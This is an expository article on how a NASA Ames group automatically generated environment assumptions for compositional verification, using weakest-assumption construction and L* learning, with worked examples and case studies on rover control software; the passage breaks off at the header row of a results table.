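# Learning environment assumptions for compositional verification at NASA Ames

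## The problem: checking one component without the whole system

Compositional verification proves properties of a large software system by checking its components separately. A component rarely behaves correctly in every possible setting, so anyone checking it alone has to state assumptions about the rest of the system. For a long time people wrote these assumptions by hand. From 2002, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center in California developed ways to find them automatically.

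### Model checking and state explosion

A model checker takes a finite model of a system and a required property, and visits every state the model can reach. It reports either that the property holds or a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. Testing tries only some of the possible runs, which matters most for concurrent software, where several threads run at once and an error may depend on one rare ordering of their steps. *Component Verification with Automatically Generated Assumptions* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2005) recounts a success at Ames with the Remote Agent, artificial-intelligence software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, launched in October 1998. Before the software flew, Ames engineers model-checked the part that executes plans and found three critical errors that testing had missed.

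The obstacle to checking a whole system is memory. A state of the system records the state of every component, so ten components with ten states each can give up to ten billion combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem called state explosion. A model checker has to store the states it has explored, and Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, considered that impossible for most realistic systems.

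### False alarms and hand-written assumptions

Checking one component at a time avoids the multiplication, but the model checker still needs some model of the component's environment, meaning everything it interacts with. The default is the most general environment, which may invoke any action of the interface in any order and may refuse any service the component asks for. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), called this overly pessimistic. Their example is a component whose threads always take a lock before accessing a variable they share with the environment. The most general environment can access the variable without taking the lock, so the model checker reports a race, even if the real environment would never cause one.

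The older remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones (1983) and Amir Pnueli (1984) set out in two early, much-cited papers. It was first used to develop concurrent programs top-down, under the names "rely-guarantee" and "assumption-commitment", and only later to break up model-checking problems. The method is to check a component under an assumption about its environment, then check that the environment meets the assumption. The lecture slides *Automated Compositional Verification* (Păsăreanu, 2012) give some examples: no program closes a file before opening it, and a spacecraft starts docking only after it has jettisoned its launch abort system.

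Such assumptions were hard to find, though they look easy once written. A developer would check the component in the most general environment, get a counterexample that could not happen in practice, write an assumption to exclude it, and try again. An assumption that is too weak leaves false alarms, while one that is too strong forbids things the real environment does, so the second check fails. Cobleigh and Păsăreanu's group blamed this manual work for the limited practical impact of the earlier methods. Finkbeiner, Schewe and Brill, who had a rival technique, also wrote in *Automatic Synthesis of Assumptions for Compositional Model Checking* (2006) that finding an assumption by hand takes detailed insight into how the processes cooperate.

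### The group at NASA Ames

Dimitra Giannakopoulou worked at Ames through RIACS, a research institute of the Universities Space Research Association, and Corina Păsăreanu worked there through the contractor Kestrel Technology. Howard Barringer came on leave from the University of Manchester. Jamieson Cobleigh, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, joined through a summer student programme, and Mihaela Gheorghiu Bobaru, of the University of Toronto, took part later.

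In its papers, the group repeatedly gives the same reason for this work: software that reacts to events without human intervention needs extensive verification before a mission can depend on it. The environment in such missions is also hard to predict, so the group saw a second use for assumptions. A program could monitor the real environment during operation and issue a warning when the environment violates the assumption.

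The main papers, in order:

- 2002: Giannakopoulou and colleagues compute an assumption directly from a component and a property. (The 2005 journal article expands this paper.)
- 2003: Cobleigh and colleagues replace the direct computation with L*, an algorithm that learns automata by asking questions. In the same year Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, add rules that make assumptions about both components at once.
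- 2004: Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, carry assumptions from design models over to program code.
- 2006: Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, connect the learning method to SPIN, a widely used model checker.
- 2007: *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification* (2007) presents a way to learn assumptions that mention fewer actions.
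- 2008: Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, bring the learning work together in one journal article.

### Components, properties and errors

All of these papers use labelled transition systems (LTSs) as models. An LTS is a finite state machine whose transitions are labelled with the names of actions. Formally, an LTS M is a quadruple ⟨Q, αM, δ, q0⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, αM is the alphabet of actions that other components can observe, δ is the set of transitions between states, and q0 is the initial state. Each transition is labelled with either an action from αM or the symbol τ, which marks an internal step that the environment can neither observe nor influence. A trace is a sequence of observable actions that the LTS can perform from its initial state.

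The 2002 paper gives a small example with two LTSs, Writer and Mutex. The Writer acquires the mutex (a lock that only one party can hold at a time), enters its critical section to update a shared variable, then exits the section and releases the mutex. The environment can also acquire the mutex. The Writer's actions are W.acquire, W.enterCS, W.exitCS and W.release, and the environment has the same four with the prefix E.

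Parallel composition, written M1 || M2, joins two LTSs into one whose states are pairs of states, one from each component. Both components must perform an action together if it belongs to both alphabets. Any other action changes the state of only one component. Writer and Mutex therefore synchronise on W.acquire and W.release, while the Writer performs W.enterCS without the Mutex. Because shared actions need both components, one component can block another. For example, W.acquire cannot happen while the environment holds the mutex.

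A safety property specifies which sequences of actions are acceptable, so any violation can be shown with a finite trace. The group writes a property P as an LTS that has no τ steps and is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one next state for a given action. An LTS M satisfies P if every trace of M is a trace of P once the actions outside P's alphabet are removed. The LTS for mutual exclusion has three states: nobody is in a critical section, the Writer is in its section, or the environment is in its section.

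To find violations, the model checker turns P into an error automaton, P_err. It adds an error state π, and if a state of P has no transition for an action in P's alphabet, it adds one from that state to π. In the mutual exclusion property, for instance, E.enterCS leads to π while the Writer is in its critical section. M violates P exactly when M || P_err can reach π, so the model checker only has to search for that state.

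### The two-premise rule

The assume-guarantee triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ claims that any system which contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. Since A is itself an automaton, a model checker can decide the claim by composing A, M and P_err and looking for π. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the search and the claim agree. Writing "true" for the assumption that allows everything, the basic rule for a system of two components is:

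1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨P⟩

The rule is sound. By the second premise, any system containing M2 satisfies A, so M1 || M2 satisfies A. Since M1 || M2 also contains M1, it satisfies P by the first premise.

Neither premise composes M1 with M2, so checking the two premises can take less work than checking the whole system. How much less depends on A. If A reproduces all the behaviour of M2, the second premise holds trivially, but checking the first amounts to checking the whole system again. If A is "true", the first premise puts M1 back in the most general environment, which brings back the false alarms. A useful assumption is small, strong enough to ensure that M1 meets the property, and weak enough for M2 to satisfy.

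### Building the weakest assumption

There is one assumption that always settles the question. The weakest assumption A_w of a component M, for a property P, admits exactly those environments in which M satisfies P. In symbols, for every environment E:

⟨true⟩ M || E ⟨P⟩ if and only if ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A_w⟩

With A_w in the rule, the system satisfies P if M2 satisfies A_w, and violates P if M2 does not. With an arbitrary assumption, a failure of the second premise could just mean that the assumption was a bad choice.

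An assumption should include only actions that the environment takes part in. For components M1 and M2 and a property P, the right set of actions is the interface alphabet, (αM1 ∪ αP) ∩ αM2. The formula includes the property's alphabet because a property can constrain actions that the component never performs. For example, mutual exclusion depends on E.enterCS, which is in neither Writer's nor Mutex's alphabet.

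Giannakopoulou and colleagues showed in 2002 how to construct the weakest assumption without knowing anything about the environment. They built the three-step procedure into the LTSA, an existing model checker for labelled transition systems.

The tool composes the component with P_err and hides the component's internal actions by renaming them to τ, since the environment can't control them. It then shrinks the result by merging states that behave alike. If π is unreachable, the property holds in every environment and the tool stops.

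In the example, the component is Writer together with Mutex, and all the W actions become τ. Four states remain besides π: the environment is outside its critical section without the mutex, outside with the mutex, inside with the mutex, or inside without it. From the last state, a τ step leads to π, because the Writer can take the free mutex and enter its own critical section.

The tool propagates the error backwards by turning any state that can reach π through τ steps alone into π as well, because no environment can guarantee that the component will avoid the error from there. It also discards states from which π is unreachable. If the initial state becomes π, the property is false in every environment. In the example, the state "inside without the mutex" merges into π, which leaves three ordinary states.

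After the first two steps, one sequence of environment actions may still lead to several states. The tool makes the automaton deterministic with the subset construction, a textbook method in which each new state stands for a set of old ones. The group modified this method so that any set containing π counts as π, because the environment must avoid any sequence of actions that might cause an error. To make the automaton complete, the tool then adds a sink state, which permits every action, and directs every missing transition to it. Finally, it deletes π and all transitions into it, which leaves the assumption.

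For Writer and Mutex the second step already gives a deterministic automaton, so only completion and deletion are left. The result is small enough to write out:

| Position of the environment | E.acquire | E.release | E.enterCS | E.exitCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, without the mutex | outside, with the mutex | sink | forbidden | forbidden |
| Outside, with the mutex | sink | outside, without the mutex | inside, with the mutex | forbidden |
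| Inside, with the mutex | sink | forbidden | forbidden | outside, with the mutex |
| Sink | sink | sink | sink | sink |

The environment must hold the mutex from before it enters its critical section until after it leaves. The tool derives this requirement from the Writer, the Mutex and the mutual exclusion property alone.

The sink entries leave the environment free to release a mutex it does not hold. The assumption does not need to forbid this because the Mutex never takes part in that action at that point, so the action cannot happen in the composed system.

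The proof that the construction yields the weakest assumption relies on the fact that removing all actions outside the assumption's alphabet from the error traces of M || P_err gives the error traces of the assumption's error automaton. If an environment satisfied the assumption but the composed system violated P, the environment's part of the violating trace would be an error trace of the assumption, which is a contradiction. If an environment violates the assumption, that violating trace matches an error trace of M || P_err, and the two combine into a trace on which the whole system violates P.

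### Three verdicts, and what they cost

Ordinary component checking returns "true" if the property holds in all environments and "false" if even one environment can break it. The 2002 method has three possible results: the property holds in every environment, it fails in every environment, or it holds in exactly those environments that satisfy an assumption, which the tool prints. The second result means the fault lies in the component, while the third shows the developer what kind of environment to provide.

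The Ames group pointed to earlier work on related problems, namely controller synthesis and "submodule construction", the problem of finding a missing part that makes a given part meet a specification. Philip Merlin and Gregor von Bochmann had outlined a partly manual solution to submodule construction for communication protocols in 1983. The Ames group claimed that, to its knowledge, it was the first to apply such work directly to model checking.

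A correct assumption can still be of little use. The 2005 article gives the example of a component that performs action *a* and then expects action *b*, with a property that permits *b* only at the start. The weakest assumption prevents a violation by never allowing that *b*, so the component is permanently stuck after its first *a*. Giannakopoulou and colleagues therefore offered a variant that also treats such deadlocks as errors and propagates them backwards.

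The larger worry was the amount of computation. The third step is exponential in the worst case, because the subset construction can turn n states into as many as 2^n sets. The group had reason to expect better in practice. Components with narrow interfaces shrink a good deal in the first step, and when the group tried the method on software for K9, an experimental Mars rover, backward propagation removed nearly all the non-determinism before the third step began. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of models. Finkbeiner and colleagues were less hopeful about the weakest assumption in general, because it has to account for everything any environment might do and so usually has a large state space.

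The direct construction also computes no partial results. If the component is so large that the computation runs out of memory, the developer gets no assumption. Cobleigh and colleagues cited this weakness of the earlier algorithm when they turned to learning in 2003. A learning algorithm starts from a crude assumption and corrects it step by step, so the developer still has an intermediate assumption if memory runs out, and the proof may succeed well before the algorithm reaches the weakest assumption.

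## How L* learns an assumption, step by step

L* learns a regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. Dana Angluin published the algorithm in 1987. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) said that variations of it still completely dominated the field. The Ames group used Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire's improved version from 1993 but still called it L*.

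In the Ames method, the strings are sequences of interface actions, and the unknown language is the set of traces that the weakest assumption A_w allows. Nobody has to construct A_w beforehand, because L* only needs correct answers to certain questions about it, and a model checker can supply them.

### The observation table

The answers come from the Teacher, in full a "minimally adequate teacher". Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined the two kinds of question it must answer. A membership query asks whether a particular string is in the unknown language. An equivalence query, which the Ames papers call a conjecture, submits an automaton and asks whether it recognises exactly that language. If it does not, the Teacher returns a counterexample, a string that is in only one of the two languages. Angluin required a learning method to work no matter which counterexample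 the Teacher returns, which matters here because a model checker reports whatever violation it happens to find.

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and the cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. L* provisionally treats prefixes with identical rows as leading to the same state. If two rows differ, their prefixes must lead to different states in any automaton for the language, because some suffix is acceptable after one prefix but not the other.

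Write S for the prefixes that currently count as separate states, E for the suffixes, Σ for the alphabet and λ for the empty string. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with S = E = {λ}. Make a row for every prefix in S and for every extension of such a prefix by one action from Σ, and fill in the cells with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every extension has the same row as some prefix in S. If an extension has a new row, add it to S, make rows for its own extensions, and repeat.
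3. Build an automaton with one state for each prefix in S. The initial state is λ, and a state is accepting if its prefix is in the language. From state s, action a leads to the state whose row matches the row of sa.
4. Submit this automaton as a conjecture. If the Teacher accepts it, stop. Otherwise extract a suffix from the counterexample, add it to E, and go back to filling in the table.

Rivest and Schapire contributed the extraction in step 4. The learner cuts a counterexample c of length m after its first i actions. Those i actions lead the conjectured automaton to a state, which has a prefix s in S. The learner replaces the first i actions with s and makes a membership query for the result. For i = 0 the query is c itself, so the answer is correct for c. For i = m the answer is the conjecture's classification of c, which is wrong. The answer must therefore change between two consecutive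 cuts, and the actions after the later cut form the new suffix.

A binary search finds such a change with about log m queries. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, remark that the procedure is tricky to implement and that its correctness has sometimes been disputed. But it guarantees progress. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, explain that the new column separates two rows that used to match. The table is then no longer closed, so L* has to add a state.

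### A model checker as the Teacher

To answer a membership query for a trace t, the Teacher turns t into an LTS that performs the actions of t in order and then stops, and checks ⟨t⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this triple holds exactly when A_w allows t. The proof treats this LTS as an environment for M1 and applies the definition of A_w.

These checks take little computation because they involve only M1, and the LTSA implementation simulates the trace directly instead of running a full model check. Once a trace violates a safety property, every extension of it does too, so the Teacher can answer "false" for the extensions without checking them.

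Conjectures are harder to check because the Teacher has no copy of A_w to compare them with, so it tests them in the two-premise rule instead. Each conjectured automaton has a single rejecting state, and deleting that state leaves an LTS that can serve as the assumption A.

- Oracle 1 checks ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If the check fails, A is too weak: it allows a trace on which M1 violates P. The Teacher strips the trace of all actions outside Σ and returns it to L* as a behaviour to remove.
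- Oracle 2 runs only after Oracle 1 has succeeded, and checks ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. If this succeeds as well, both premises hold and the tool reports that the system satisfies P.
- If Oracle 2 fails, M2 can do something that A forbids. The Teacher replays that trace on M1, exactly as for a membership query. If M1 violates P, the system has a real error. If M1 stays safe, A was too strong, and L* gets the trace as a behaviour to add.

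For a real error, the tool also builds a counterexample for the whole system. It combines the trace from M2 with the violating trace from M1 by synchronising their common actions and interleaving the rest.

Unlike Angluin's Teacher, this one accepts any assumption that completes the proof, even if it differs from A_w. Every counterexample it returns is still a true difference between A and A_w. An assumption completes the proof if it allows everything M2 does on the interface and nothing that A_w forbids, and many automata may meet both conditions. Stan and colleagues study learning problems of this kind, where several languages would be correct, and let their teacher answer "don't know" when a string belongs to some of the correct languages but not others. The Ames Teacher never has to give that answer because it checks every membership query against A_w.

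### A worked example: the Input/Output channel

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate the method with a communication channel that has two components, Input and Output. Input repeats the cycle *input*, *send*, *ack*, and Output repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*. The two synchronise on *send* and *ack*. The property, Order, requires *input* and *output* to alternate, beginning with *input*.

With Input as M1 and Output as M2, the interface alphabet is {*send*, *output*, *ack*}. Input never performs *output*, but the alphabet includes it because Order refers to it.

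L* begins with the empty string and its three extensions. The trace ⟨*output*⟩ is false, since it produces an output before any input. Its row differs from that of λ, so L* adds it to S and extends it. The table is now closed:

| Prefix | In S? | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | true |
| *output* | yes | false |
| *ack* | no | true |
| *send* | no | true |
| *output*, *ack* | no | false |
| *output*, *output* | no | false |
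| *output*, *send* | no | false |

The answer for ⟨*ack*⟩ is "true", even though no sensible environment would acknowledge data before receiving any, because Input cannot perform *ack* at that point. The composed system gets stuck, so nothing violates Order.

The conjecture has an accepting state for λ and a rejecting state for *output*. Deleting the rejecting state leaves the assumption A1, which has a single state and allows *send* and *ack* in any order but never *output*.

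Oracle 1 rejects A1 with the counterexample ⟨*input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*⟩, which contains two inputs with no output between them. Restricted to interface actions, this trace is ⟨*send*, *ack*⟩. The environment cannot prevent the second *input* because it is not an interface action, so the environment has to avoid acknowledging too early.

To find the suffix, L* compares two queries. The full trace ⟨*send*, *ack*⟩ is false. A1 is still in its initial state after *send*, so the next query replaces *send* with the empty string, which leaves ⟨*ack*⟩, and that is true. The answer has changed, and the new suffix is *ack*. With the extra column, *send* no longer has the same row as λ and becomes a state of its own:

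| Prefix | In S? | λ | *ack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | true | true |
| *output* | yes | false | false |
| *send* | yes | true | false |
| *ack* | no | true | true |
| *output*, then any action | no | false | false |
| *send*, *ack* | no | false | false |
| *send*, *output* | no | true | true |
| *send*, *send* | no | true | true |

The resulting assumption, A2, has two states. In the initial state it allows *ack*, which leaves the state unchanged, and *send*, which leads to the second state. In the second state it does not allow *ack*, but it allows *output* and *send*, which both lead back to the initial state. Oracle 1 accepts A2 because, under A2, Input never gets an acknowledgement before the output has appeared. Oracle 2 accepts it because Output always performs *output* between *send* and *ack*. The channel therefore satisfies Order, and the proof took two conjectures.

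If Output were faulty and could acknowledge immediately after *send*, the run would have ended at the same point with the opposite verdict. Oracle 2 would return ⟨*send*, *ack*⟩, a trace that A2 forbids. Replaying it on Input leads to two inputs in a row, so the Teacher would report a real violation of Order.

### When the assumption is too strong

Cobleigh and colleagues then replace Output with Output′, which can perform *send* several times before it produces an output. Learning proceeds as before until Oracle 2 checks A2, when it now returns the counterexample ⟨*send*, *send*, *output*⟩. The second *send* takes A2 back to its initial state, where it forbids *output*.

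The Teacher replays the trace on Input. Input must receive an acknowledgement and a new input before it can send again, so it blocks the second *send*. The run ends without a violation, which means A2 was too strong. L* had merged the state after two sends with the initial state because their rows agreed on the suffixes λ and *ack*. The counterexample yields the suffix *output*, which separates them.

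The next conjecture, A3, has three states. One of them is a sink that allows everything, and A3 enters it whenever the environment offers an action that Input cannot take at the start or just after a *send*. But A3 is too weak again. It still treats the position after ⟨*send*, *output*⟩ as the initial state, and from the initial state *ack* leads to the sink. A3 therefore allows ⟨*send*, *output*, *ack*, *output*⟩, in which a second output can follow without a second input. Once L* has split that state, it arrives at A4:

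| Position | *send* | *output* | *ack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | data sent | forbidden | sink |
| Data sent | sink | output produced | forbidden |
| Output produced | sink | forbidden | start |
| Sink | sink | sink | sink |

A4 is the weakest assumption, and both oracles accept it. The environment may produce an output only after a *send* and only once per *send*, and it must do so before it acknowledges. The sink entries cover actions that Input would block anyway, as in the mutex example.

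The four assumptions have one, two, three and four states. L* always conjectures the smallest automaton that agrees with the table, and each counterexample forces at least one more state. Splitting a state can add some traces to the language and remove others. For example, A2 gains ⟨*send*, *output*⟩ but loses ⟨*send*, *ack*⟩, which A1 allowed. This happens because the table covers only a few strings, and L* extrapolates to all the others from rows that happen to match.

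### Termination and cost

Cobleigh and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops with the right verdict. The verdict is right because the tool reports success only when both premises hold, and reports an error only when it has found a trace of M2 on which M1 violates P.

The procedure always terminates. Each counterexample shows a difference between the current assumption and A_w, and L* is guaranteed to find its target language if it keeps receiving such counterexamples. A run that does not end earlier will therefore eventually conjecture A_w, which Oracle 1 accepts by definition. Oracle 2 then either accepts A_w, which proves the property, or finds a trace of M2 outside A_w. Replaying such a trace on M1 always produces a violation, so the run ends in that case too.

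Let n be the number of states in the smallest complete automaton for A_w's language, counting the rejecting state. Each conjecture has at least one more state than the last, and none has more than n, so L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. For the channel, n is 5, so the limit is four, and the run with Output′ made three.

The number of membership queries is O(kn² + n log m), where k is the number of actions in the alphabet and m is the length of the longest counterexample. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems* (2017) explains both terms. The table has at most n + kn rows and n columns, so it has at most n(n + kn) cells, or 100 for the channel. The binary searches add log m queries for each of at most n counterexamples. Vaandrager and colleagues still listed this as the best known bound in 2021, and their own algorithm, L#, matches it.

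Because n in these bounds is the size of the weakest assumption, A_w, L* still has the exponential worst case of the direct construction. It can avoid this only by stopping early, either because it finds a real error or because an assumption stronger than A_w is enough, as A2 was for Output. The bounds also don't include the time needed to check each conjecture, which takes at least one model-checking run. Cobleigh and colleagues expected assumptions to stay much smaller than the environments they stand for, since well-designed components tend to have small interfaces.

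If a run is interrupted after Oracle 1 has accepted the latest assumption, a developer can still rely on M1 satisfying P in every environment that meets that assumption, even though Oracle 2 never finished. The assumption is only a guess if Oracle 1 has not accepted it. The entries in the observation table are correct either way, because each one records whether a particular sequence of environment actions can lead to a violation.

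The method can also run without M2, which only Oracle 2 uses. Cobleigh and colleagues proposed replacing that oracle with a conformance checker, a tool that generates test sequences to expose any difference between a specification and an implementation. L* would then continue until it reached A_w. Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou later judged that this required too much computation. When the property and the assumption have the same alphabet, they instead checked whether the assumption allows every trace that P allows. With this simpler check, L* can stop before it reaches A_w, because the check does not cover traces that violate P but that M1 would never take part in.

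### More than two components

The method applies unchanged to a system with more than two components if the components are split into two groups. But the tool then has to compose the components within each group, which brings back some of the state explosion.

The alternative is recursion. Oracle 2 has to check that M2 || … || Mn satisfies the assumption A1. This is a verification problem of the same form as the original, with A1 as the property, so the tool can start a new round of learning to solve it. At level j it looks for an assumption Aj such that:

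- ⟨Aj⟩ Mj ⟨Aj−1⟩
- ⟨true⟩ Mj+1 || … || Mn ⟨Aj⟩

At the first level, P replaces Aj−1. At the last level, only Mn remains on the right, and the tool checks it directly. Correctness and termination follow by induction from the theorem for two components.

Păsăreanu gives the example of five user threads and an arbiter that grants them resources. The first user must satisfy the property under the assumption A1, the second must satisfy A1 under A2, and so on, until the arbiter must satisfy A5 by itself. The tool never composes any two of the six components.

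The rounds of learning are nested. Each time an assumption at one level passes Oracle 1, the tool starts a run at the level below. If that run finds a violation, the assumption above may have to change, and the learning below then starts again. In 2003 Cobleigh and colleagues listed this recursion as a future direction but were unsure how meaningful it would be in practice. By 2006 Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou had built it into the tool they connected to SPIN.

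## Using the method on Mars rover software, from design to code

The Ames group's main test case was the part of the K9 rover's control software that carries out plans. Rover plans had traditionally been fixed sequences of actions, but K9's could branch on conditions and leave an action's start time open, so the software had to monitor the rover and its surroundings while carrying out a plan.

Several components run in parallel to do this. The Executive coordinates the others. ExecCondChecker monitors conditions on the rover's state, ExecTimerChecker monitors conditions on time, and ActionExecution sends commands to the rover. The components share variables and synchronize through mutexes and condition variables, which let a thread sleep until another thread wakes it.

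### A bug in K9's design

One of K9's developers suspected an error in how the Executive and ExecCondChecker shared the variable savedWakeupStruct, but could not produce a run that showed it. The variable belongs to ExecCondChecker. The developer required that once the Executive has read the variable, ExecCondChecker must not read it until the Executive has cleared it.

The developers had documented the synchronisation between threads in informal flowcharts, which looked much like LTSs. Giannakopoulou and colleagues translated them by hand into about 700 lines of FSP, the input language of the LTSA tool. They modelled the mutexes and condition variables first, then the threads that use them. They found several deadlocks and data races by model checking, and also used the models to try out fixes quickly.

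For the shared variable, the group took ExecCondChecker as M1 and the Executive as M2. In 2003 Cobleigh and colleagues ran the L* method on this pair:

| Check | States in the assumption | States explored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 | 1 | 5 | too weak |
| Oracle 1 | 2 | 268 | too weak |
| Oracle 1 | 3 | 235 | too weak |
| Oracle 1 | 5 | 464 | strong enough |
| Oracle 2 | 5 | 32 | real violation |

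The largest step in the learning run explored 464 states, while checking the whole system directly explored 3,630. But the learning run took 8.639 seconds and the direct check took only 0.535 seconds. Cobleigh's group believed the memory savings would outweigh the extra time. The savings had no practical value on this model, since LTSA could check the whole system so quickly.

The bug occurs when the Executive acquires a mutex called exec, reads the variable, and decides that the condition stored there is irrelevant. It then waits on a condition variable associated with exec. Waiting automatically releases the mutex, so ExecCondChecker can read the variable before the Executive has cleared it. In the fixed version, the Executive clears the variable before it checks whether the condition is relevant.

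In 2002 Giannakopoulou and colleagues reported the opposite result for the same property. Their direct construction gave a seven-state assumption that the environment should acquire a mutex before reading the variable and hold the mutex until it has cleared the variable. They found that the Executive's design satisfied this assumption, which gave the developers confidence in it. The group checked several versions of the software over the years, so the 2002 model may have been of a different version. A hand-made model can also easily omit a detail like the release of a mutex during a wait, in which case no model checker can find the bug.

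In the 2002 study, the group checked for a possible data race on a shared variable and expected the tool to require that the environment hold the mutex during every access, as in the Writer example. Instead, the tool produced a weaker assumption with 12 states that also accounted for the variable's values. While the environment holds the mutex, only the environment can change the variable, so it can never write one value and then read another. The assumption sends such impossible sequences to the sink state.

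### Carrying the assumption over to Java code

A correct design can still lead to an incorrect program. In 2004 Giannakopoulou and colleagues proposed using the assumption from the design to check the code. They applied the two premises to the code of ExecCondChecker and the Executive instead of to their models. If either check fails, the counterexample points to a mismatch between the model and the code.

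The group used Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker from Ames that analyses compiled Java programs. K9's software was about 25,000 lines of C++, so they worked with a Java translation from an earlier study. The translation had about 7,200 lines and covered only the core functions, with stubs for the rest. Even this was too large for JPF to explore in full, so the group started only the Executive and ExecCondChecker threads and gave them a plan with a single node and no time conditions. With more threads or a more complex plan, JPF ran out of memory.

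The assumption refers to actions in the design, while a Java program has method calls and locks. The group mapped each action to a method call or to locking or unlocking an object, and inserted an extra call by hand wherever one of these events occurs. Each extra call advances the automata for the assumption and the property. If the assumption does not allow the event, JPF abandons that run, because no permitted environment would produce it. If the property does not allow it, JPF reports a violation.

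JPF can only analyse complete programs, so each component also needed an artificial environment. For ExecCondChecker, the group wrote a driver that loops forever. On each pass it chooses whether to take the exec lock and which of four methods to call, and JPF explores every choice. For the Executive, they replaced ExecCondChecker's methods with stubs. The stub that reads the saved variable, for example, can return an object or nothing.

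JPF found the same bug in the code that the group had found in the design. After the fix, the whole system passed, but the first premise unexpectedly failed because the group's assumption was too weak for the code of ExecCondChecker. It was too weak because the design model already contained a second assumption, that the Executive always holds the exec lock when it accesses the variable. The group had built this in on the developer's advice, so the tool never had to generate it. With both assumptions in place, the first premise held, and the Executive satisfied both.

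An automatically generated assumption is therefore only as complete as the model it is generated from. The mistake was harmless here because it caused a check to fail, which led the group to look for the cause.

| Check of the corrected code | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 952.85 MB | 12 min 23 s |
| Premise 1, second assumption as an automaton | 315.98 MB | 6 min 55 s |
| Premise 1, second assumption built into the driver | 255.96 MB | 4 min 49 s |
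| Premise 2, original assumption | 118.97 MB | 1 min 16 s |

Checking the Executive against the second assumption took at most about 121 MB and 67 seconds. Each separate check therefore used at most about a third of the memory of the whole-system check, and together they took less time. These figures exclude the work of generating the assumption, instrumenting the code and writing the environments. The advantage disappeared for the version with the bug, where the whole-system check found the error in 10 seconds using 23 MB.

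Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou later noted that the savings were larger for designs than for Java code. They suggested that the extra detail in code makes the state spaces larger and may hide some of the benefit.

### The Mars Exploration Rover arbiter

The group's own 2006 study used a larger design, taken from the flight software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed for the Mars Exploration Rovers. In this software, 11 user threads for jobs such as driving, imaging and communicating with Earth compete for 15 shared resources. An arbiter, about 3,000 lines of C, decides which requests to grant. The group modelled a smaller version with five users and five resources in Promela, the input language of SPIN. They ran SPIN on this model, not on the flight code, to check that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time.

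To get results quickly, the group left SPIN unchanged and had their learning program call it for every query. Each call required writing a new model, translating it into C, compiling it and running it. For a typical membership query, compiling took 1.283 seconds and the check took 0.011 seconds. Generating an assumption for one user took 852 queries and about 818 seconds. The group cut the time to 185 seconds by compiling the component once and the queries separately.

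Because of this overhead, the running times are a poor measure of the method, but the memory figures are more reliable. Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou reported significant memory savings over whole-system checking. With the recursive method, the assumptions for the first three users had 12 states each, and those for the last two had six.

The group had also made the problem easier by using only the actions that appear in the property, whereas earlier assumptions used every action in the interface alphabet. Two years later, Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote that the method with this hand-picked alphabet had improved on whole-system checking by orders of magnitude. This raised the question of whether a tool could find a small alphabet automatically.

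### Learning with fewer actions

A small client-server system shows how much the alphabet matters. Two clients request a resource, and a server grants or denies each request. A client that gets the resource uses it and then cancels its reservation. The property to verify is that only one client has the resource at a time.

With the clients as M1 and the server as M2, the interface alphabet has eight actions: *request*, *grant*, *deny* and *cancel* for each client. With this alphabet, L* learns an assumption with eight states. The property only involves grants and cancellations, and with just those four actions, L* learns an assumption with three states: nobody has the resource, client 1 has it, or client 2 has it.

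A proof with a smaller alphabet is still valid, because the two-premise rule works for any assumption. A reported violation may be false, though. Suppose someone also leaves out *client2.cancel*. The server can produce this correct trace:

⟨*client2.request*, *client2.grant*, *client2.cancel*, *client1.request*, *client1.grant*⟩

Only ⟨*client2.grant*, *client1.grant*⟩ remains in the reduced alphabet. When the Teacher replays this on the clients, nothing forces client 2 to cancel before client 1 gets the resource, so the Teacher finds a violation that cannot occur in the real system.

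Alphabet refinement, which the group introduced in 2007, detects such false violations and corrects the alphabet:

1. Start with the interface actions that appear in the property.
2. Run the learning method. If it proves the property, stop.
3. If it reports a violation, replay the trace from M2 on M1 again, this time with all its interface actions. If M1 still violates the property, the error is real, so stop.
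4. Otherwise, compare the trace from M2 with the false counterexample, add actions on which they differ, and start learning again.

The group tried several ways to choose the new actions. One adds every action that occurs in only one of the two traces. In the example above, the only such action is *client2.cancel*. The others scan both traces from the beginning or the end, and add the actions at the first position where the traces disagree. These may add fewer actions at a time but need more rounds. The scan from the end did slightly better than the alternatives in the group's experiments.

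Păsăreanu's group proved that each round adds at least one new action, so the process must stop. In the worst case it ends up with the full interface alphabet, where the original method gives the right answer. But learning starts from scratch after every change.

The group then built versions of the rover arbiter with two to six users and checked them in LTSA, on a computer with 1 GB of memory. The table compares learning with alphabet refinement against whole-system checking:

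| Users | Largest assumption | Memory, learning | Time, learning | Memory, whole system | Time, whole system |
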